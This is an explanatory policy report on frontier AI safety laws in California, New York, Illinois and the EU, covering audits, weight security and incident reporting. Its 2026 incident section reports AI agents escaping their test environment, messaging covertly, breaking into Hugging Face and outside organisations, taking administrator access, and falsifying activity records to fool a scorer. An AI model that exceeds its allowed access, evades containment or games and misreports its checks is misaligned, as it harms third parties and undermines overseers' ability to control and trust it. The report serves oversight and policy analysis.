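New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to write and implement a safety and security protocol with reasonable protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer would also have needed appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm",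 which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The bill would have prohibited any release that created such a risk.

Under this text, a court could have found Brindle's password system unreasonable even if Brindle had described it honestly. The text would thus have set a loose minimum standard, much like the one in SB 1047. An earlier version of the text also required a yearly independent audit, but the legislature dropped that clause before it voted in June.

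Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the new year. New York governors often make such deals, known as chapter amendments. The amending law, passed in early 2026, removed the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

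| | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 and signed that December | RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Security of weights | Describe own practices and follow them | Write and implement a protocol with reasonable protections | Describe own practices, in more detail, and follow them |
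| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Hochul presented the alignment with California as an advantage because the country's leading technology states would share a benchmark. Developers do save some work by writing one framework for both states. But New York could have kept its release ban without requiring a second framework, so the convenience of a single framework does not explain why the ban was removed.

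From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a framework in New York as well. Kodama and Chen point out that it must be more detailed than the one California requires. The extra detail should make a weak plan like Brindle's easier to spot, but it may also encourage cautious drafting, since the state can enforce every specific promise. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers and publish yearly reports. Illinois has since gone further than both states by requiring a yearly audit in SB 315.

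### Whether disclosure can produce a standard

ARI considers SB 53 a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". Its main complaint is that developers set their own standards. On ARI's reading, a large company could in effect admit in its published framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the company then discovered a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

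Few companies would publish an admission as extreme as the one in the first example. An honest and unambitious framework like Brindle's is more likely, and SB 53 permits that too. ARI is also right that a company can drop a promise by publishing an updated policy.

ARI wants a national law under which a federal agency can set standards, starting from companies' best current practices, and can change which models and developers the law covers. It also wants officials to have legal powers to act in an emergency. Wiener, by contrast, said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard. ARI's position is stronger because California's legislature can fix a weak law in its next session, while Congress may take years even when its members agree that a change is needed.

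Defenders of SB 53 reply that governments need evidence before they can write good standards, and that disclosure supplies it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, also defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

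*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, contains the fullest version of this reply. The paper describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safeguards while they give officials information on which to base later rules.

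Reviewing the year since SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues find that once hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorization, and the authors expect more such incidents, with worse consequences. They consider SB 53 a critical first step and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. But they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider some basic questions still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

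Two members of the writing group have ties to the approach it assesses. Cuéllar co-led the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another member now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The group's doubts about incident reporting are therefore more informative than its praise for the approach.

The argument from evidence seems weakest as a reply to ARI when applied to the security of weights. Someone drafting a security standard would want to know which defences failed and which held. Frameworks contain mostly promises, with the sensitive details redacted, and many companies had already published such plans before the law took effect. Information about failures would have to come from incident reports, but companies do not have to report a theft that injures nobody. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency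 Services must report on incidents every year, but only in anonymised, aggregated form.

California may still get its standards. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. Disclosure has led to proposals for standards, roughly as SB 53's defenders predicted, although publicised accidents seem to have contributed more than filings under the law.

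None of the recommendations is law yet, and the legislature does not return until 7 December (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). California also passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement generally applies to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it binds American companies that offer such models in the EU.

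"Adequate" is about as vague as "reasonable", but a code of practice makes it more concrete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Each signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, and then take measures adequate to meet that goal. The goal must at least cover outside attackers other than states, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. If Brindle kept its password system, it would break its promises under the code.

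Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. They examine the model's risks and do not audit the company's security. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

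The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not license models in advance. American users benefit to some extent, because the weights a company secures for the European market are usually the same ones it uses in the United States. But if the company fails to meet the European level of protection, only European officials can enforce it.

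## January to July 2026: Illinois passes the first audit requirement

During 2025, legislators in California and New York removed the audit clauses from their frontier AI bills before the final votes. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which kept its audit clause and will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year from 1 January 2028. The auditor will check whether the company has met the law's requirements on risk management and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

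Apart from the audit requirement, most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from California's law. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and requires much the same framework. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers that already comply with the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending for more than a year. The legislature settled most of the details of the audit requirement in ten days in May.

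### Eight weeks from text to signature

In February 2026, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced a bill under the same title. *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) combined a published framework and incident reports with plans for a public computing cloud. In April the Senate held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that legislators were also negotiating privately with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. Edly-Allen had sponsored the Senate version of a stricter House bill that would also have required companies to plan how to protect children who use chatbots. She dropped that bill in favor of SB 315 because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations, although Anthropic had supported the stricter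 bill.

SB 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025 without a final vote. On 11 May 2026 Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text and already included a yearly audit requirement. OpenAI endorsed the bill two days later. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told Moore that the company ultimately wanted national standards, but that state laws like this one were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach." OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

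The strategy makes sense for a company that must publish a framework in California anyway, because a third state with the same rules adds little work and makes differing state rules less likely. But uniformity can't fully explain the endorsement, since the audit requirement was the part of the bill that differed from the other two laws. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, opposed the requirement partly because, he said, the three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first year of such laws.

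The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, required the auditor to follow "best practices" but set no qualifications for the role. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee that he saw nothing in it to prohibit his next-door neighbour from doing the job, and the text contained no such prohibition. Edly-Allen filed a replacement on 19 May, the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and its audit clause became law.

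| | Text of 11 May | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| Financial ties | No rule beyond the word "independent" | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
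| Breaches the report must describe | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| What the state can see on request | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as well |

*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) credits the week's amendments jointly to the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Curran's complaint presumably explains the new qualifications. The agency has to run the scheme, so it had an obvious interest in another addition, the fees that large developers must pay towards its costs. Developers had most to gain from the wider redactions, but before Edly-Allen added them, Anthropic's lobbyist had told a Senate committee that the company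 supported the bill.

Schweikert does not attribute the later start date to any one of the four. The most likely reason is that hardly anyone was ready to carry out such an audit. The first version would have started the audit requirement seven months after the legislature passed it, with no established standard for auditors to follow. MultiState notes that the delay gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise. The amendment also moved the duty to publish a framework to 2028, which matters less in practice because California already requires one from the same companies.

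Two objections remained after the amendments. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told the committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This problem is more serious when a developer's promises are vague. Auditors would also have to judge whether a company has "substantially complied".

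Kudon also objected to the cost, calling the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. This is mostly wrong about SB 315, because a startup with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need an auditor. His stronger arguments were that $500 million would come to seem small as the industry grew, and that companies adapting other people's models might meet the definition of a frontier developer.

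The legislature left that last point unclear. The second amendment had said that a company modifying someone else's model counts as a frontier developer only if it meets the definition itself. The Illinois General Assembly's fourth *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted this wording on 21 May. The Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so one could argue that a bank with billions in revenue becomes a large frontier developer by fine-tuning a published frontier model. The better reading seems to be that it does not, because the bank itself would not have used anywhere near 10^26 operations.

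The Senate still passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, the day Curran himself became a chief co-sponsor, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Schweikert that his colleagues had looked into whether anyone could perform the audits and were satisfied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could. At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen said more generally that the reason was to have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs."

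### Which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028

Law firms give different dates for when the provisions take effect. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, which also appeared in National Law Review (2026), gives 2028 for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) also gives 2028 for transparency reporting. Wilson Sonsini gives 2027 for most provisions and 2028 for only the framework and the audit.

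Wilson Sonsini's version matches the statute. Section 99 puts the whole Act into effect on 1 January 2027, and only two of the duties on developers, in subsections 10(a) and 10(d), carry a later date. The timetable is therefore:

- From 1 January 2027, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report serious dangers or breaches of the Act, or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
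- From the same day, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, pay fees, run an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.
- From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and retain an auditor every year.
- By 1 January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must produce its first yearly report on incidents.

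The confusion over transparency reports probably arises because a large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the one a company wrote for California fits that definition. In 2027, a large developer should therefore summarise the assessments it made under its California framework.

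The law is also unclear about penalties. The clause that allows fines for breaking one's own framework has no delayed start, so the Illinois Attorney General might try to use it in 2027 against a company that broke its California framework. The company would answer, probably correctly, that its duty in Illinois to follow any framework starts a year later.

From 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This is the part of the Act that most resembles a licence, but the statement only has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act doesn't give the agency power to reject it because the company's security is poor. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing.

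### How an audit will work

Larkfield, the imaginary large developer, will have to retain its first auditor in 2028. The Act requires it to do so "annually" from 1 January, but sets no date by which the audit must begin or end, so Larkfield could plausibly comply by signing a contract in October. An audit in January would have little to examine, because the duty to follow a framework would be only days old in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, to find problems while nobody has to publish them.

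A company that enters the category later has 90 days before its audit duty starts. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer that first earned more than $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty would start on 1 April.

Larkfield chooses and pays the auditor. No state body licenses auditors or approves the choice. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The clause does not expressly require expertise in network security, which an auditor would badly need to check the security of model weights. An auditor without it might still struggle to show competence for that part of the job. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first,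 because traditional auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted an audit.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything Larkfield has published under the Act. Larkfield can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, take no notes and keep them confidential. These precautions are reasonable for documents that describe how to reach the weights, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare what the company said in March with what it did in June. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or simulated attacks on the network. An auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it was necessary or negotiate it in the contract.

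The auditor then tests compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. This is narrower than the description by Latham & Watkins, who say the audit covers compliance with the whole Act. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether Larkfield met it, unless Larkfield's own framework includes commitments about incidents.

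Illinois's audit requirement improves on California's law, which relies on whistleblowers. Suppose that in June 2028 an engineer at Larkfield copies the weights to a portable drive with only one approval, which the company's framework forbids. California's Attorney General might learn of this only if one of the engineer's colleagues reported it. An Illinois auditor who compares the access logs with the framework has a good chance of finding it even if nobody does.

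The auditor must next decide how much the copy matters. The report must state whether Larkfield "substantially complied", and list and explain any material deviations. An auditor who considers one copy a minor lapse may leave it out, which the text of 11 May would not have allowed. If the logs show forty such copies, omitting them would be hard to defend. The report must also assess Larkfield's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. It must list the audit staff and any conflicts of interest, explain the method and include the lead auditor's signature.

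Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details on much the same terms as in California. It must keep the complete report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

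Contrary to the National Law Review table, the agency and the Attorney General don't automatically receive full reports. They can ask for access, but the Act lets Larkfield make the same kinds of redaction in what it shows them. A company would redact findings about weak defences to protect its cybersecurity, so officials may learn least about the subject on which they most need an independent opinion. The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have let that state's Attorney General demand the full version. The Illinois Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a subpoena.

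Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties over the audit. A company that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework risks up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Larkfield will therefore be paying an auditor to gather evidence that the state could use against it, which gives the company a reason to comply during the year but also to prefer an undemanding auditor.

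### One release in March 2027, another in March 2028

Suppose Larkfield releases one model in March 2027 and a more capable one in March 2028. State law requires the following outside checks by the day of each release:

| Outside check | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of what the model can do | None | None |
| Independent review of how Larkfield protects the weights | None | None |
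| Completed compliance audit | None | None |
| Approval of the model by a public authority | None | None |

For its March 2027 model, Larkfield must have a disclosure statement on file in Illinois and publish a transparency report. The California and New York laws also require a framework. In the transparency report, Larkfield must state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. It may lawfully report that they took no part, unless it has promised to involve them.

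By March 2028 Illinois will also require a framework, and the first audit will be due that year. But Larkfield can release the model before it hires an auditor. If it hires one in October and receives the report on 20 December, it must publish the redacted version by 19 January 2029, when the model will have been on sale for about ten months. Even if the report describes serious breaches, the Act provides for fines but not for withdrawing the model, although section 30 preserves any remedies under other laws.

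Larkfield can add a check to this table through its own framework. If it promises there that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release, California's SB 53 already makes that promise binding in 2027, and the Illinois auditor would look for the test results in 2028. As in California, Larkfield could drop the promise by publishing a revised framework.

### What is still missing in 2028

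The Act does not require a completed audit before a developer releases a model. Under such a requirement, a company that releases several models a year might have had to wait for an auditor each time or rely on a report that was already months old. A check before release would probably have to be shorter and focused on the particular model. The Act has no such check, although a framework must cover how the developer reviews its own risk assessments before deciding to deploy.

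The second omission is a fixed level of security. Like California's law, the Act lets each developer choose its own level of protection, although the National Law Review article tells business customers that the Act's cybersecurity requirements for unreleased weights "set a floor". An auditor could therefore truthfully report that Brindle, Larkfield's careless competitor, has substantially complied even if its password system is its only protection. The auditor's recommendations need only cover how Brindle could comply better, so the report may never mention that a moderately skilled thief could steal the model.

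Published standards could still have an indirect effect, because the first topic in the framework is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the federal government or a professional body published a standard for protecting weights, Brindle would have to explain its approach to it. An explanation that amounted to ignoring the standard would look bad but would be lawful. Illinois cities can't require compliance either, because the Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

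Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that the bill was a positive development with modest requirements. He worried that such laws could make a low baseline the long-term norm instead of leading to something stronger. That worry has some basis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) already describes the three state laws as an effective national standard, and companies that have built their compliance programmes around one template will have an interest in keeping it. But Illinois copied the template and still added the audit clause that two larger states had dropped, with OpenAI and Anthropic in support.

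The Act also gives the audit requirement some protection if federal rules are introduced. The state agency can let developers comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the federal substitute must itself require independent audits, unlike in California and New York. A federal rule that required only disclosure would therefore not release developers from the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode the state law. A developer that chose the federal route and then missed the federal standard would be violating Illinois law.

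## 2026: what incidents and outside reviews showed about developers' security

Illinois may not have a completed audit report before late 2028. Until then, outsiders have to judge developers' security from the companies' promises, grades based largely on public documents, and whatever comes out about incidents. In 2026 the incidents were the most informative. In the most serious one, a developer's own AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company, though nobody is known to have stolen a model.

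### Promises about weights, and the pledge to pause

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks, and all but the one from the South Korean company Naver cover the security of model weights. Nine define thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that trigger stronger protection once a model has them. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires "appropriate security controls" during the development of a model that reaches its High threshold, and OpenAI decides which controls are appropriate.

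This comparison shows which subjects the companies cover, but not whether staff follow the rules or whether the rules would stop a thief. It also goes out of date quickly. The December 2025 edition counts Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, but it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced two months later.

Anthropic had promised to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, dropped this commitment, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of changes to companies' policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant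 capabilities," but he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

Karnofsky makes a good point. If crossing a threshold means months of extra work for a company, the people who measure the model have a strong reason to find that it falls just short. Anthropic responded by removing that requirement. It could instead have kept the requirement and had an outsider measure the model, although that would not have addressed Kaplan's worry about competitors.

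Anthropic's pledge to pause was probably not legally binding. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding measures attached to them. California can enforce the framework, and the Illinois auditor will presumably check it in 2028. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should still apply to the scaling policy, so Anthropic could not claim there to have safeguards it lacked.

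### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers from five of the nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

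| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |

The index has no separate grade for model weight security, and none of its 37 indicator titles mentions it. A reviewer could consider it under "Risk Treatment", one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain, but the published grade combines all four. A company with a thorough written framework and badly guarded servers could therefore do well in that domain.

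External testing has more influence on the grades. Three of the six risk assessment indicators concern it: independent review of a company's safety evaluations, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The grade may still have been right, because it concerned how OpenAI tested its models, and the failure was in the environment where it tested them. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents had forbidden internet access, but reviewers could not have learned this from public documents. The index did advise OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use began.

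The reviewers were harsher about developers' promises, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. They also found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

More direct evidence about weights emerged in December. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three of RAND's five-level scale. At that level, a company can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to spying by the most capable states. Anthropic said that countering such states required more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities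 and that it used several layers of protection. In the replies ProtoThema reports, neither company disputed the rating.

The ratings come from two unnamed people and so deserve some caution, but they fit RAND's view that developers can't hold off a determined nation-state on their own. If the ratings are right, neither company would meet SL4. A law requiring SL2 would change little at these two companies, and a law requiring SL3 might demand modest improvements.

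### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training runs, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other, but they found ways to get online and exchange messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorized internet access to 26 May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team repaired the service, removed one route the agents had used and let testing resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not realize that agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in late May.

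By 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Some of the tasks had no known solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

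Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day the staff connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

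Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

### Why California did not require a report

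Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these.

The answer is less clear for the fourth kind, which concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide it into three conditions. The model must deceive its developer to get round the developer's controls, it must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They consider the first two arguable and the third the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and cost little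 compared with the disasters the law describes.

KQED explains this more simply, saying that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better. OpenAI designed the test to see whether agents could attack practice software, not whether they would escape and attack a real company. An exclusion for everything a model did during any test would be very broad, since developers test their most capable models for months before releasing them.

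Later evidence makes the case for a report somewhat stronger. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, after Snow had testified, METR reported that agents had put considerable effort into falsifying their activity records. It found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and a court might not treat that as deceiving OpenAI. The third condition would still be in dispute, although OpenAI has stated that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible, which would help the state's argument.

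New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident in laws that take effect in January 2027, so a similar attack next year would raise the same doubts in three states instead of one. Arnold and Llerena want officials to learn of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable incidents, because reporting should provide the information needed to judge an incident rather than require it in advance.

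No American statute specifically required OpenAI to keep its agents contained, but SB 53 required it to follow its own framework. In a November lawsuit brought under laws other than SB 53, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing on purpose would probably have violated the federal law against computer hacking. That law is hard to apply here because, by OpenAI's account, no human directed the attack.

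### What the investigators were allowed to see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the agents' messages to each other. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

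This was unusually deep access for outsiders, and METR praised OpenAI for it, but OpenAI set the limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded the earlier escapes during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

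The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI's managers had responded properly to the signs in May. Most of what the public knows about those signs comes from OpenAI, whose report METR did not see before publication and did not check. A compliance auditor would start with what Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called OpenAI's "organizational failures". He told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had not addressed those failures.

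The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though it called those agents "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without the report noting it. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but an auditor would have less reason to worry about this if the law required companies to give it access.

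METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that METR could not use the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. Investigators can't easily test why that activity happened without the model, although they can still read what happened.

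### Anthropic, Meta and the incidents nobody volunteered

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches occurred during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered California's law.

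Days earlier, KQED had listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI among developers that had revealed no such events, and had warned that this did not mean none had happened. Meta soon disclosed one. Google's silence that summer is therefore poor evidence that its test environments were more secure. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local.

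A developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents to disclose, so a count of known incidents partly measures how hard each company searched. Companies that disclose incidents may therefore look worse than companies that say nothing. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

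### Whether a standard or an audit would have caught them

A standard for weight security would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not require copying any weights, and OpenAI's summary describes no loss of weights. The standard would have been more relevant to the week after the attack, when the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. A human intruder with the same access might then have looked for weights. From SL2 upwards, RAND expects developers to hire outside specialists to attack their networks. Such specialists might have found part of the agents' route, but they might also have missed it because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

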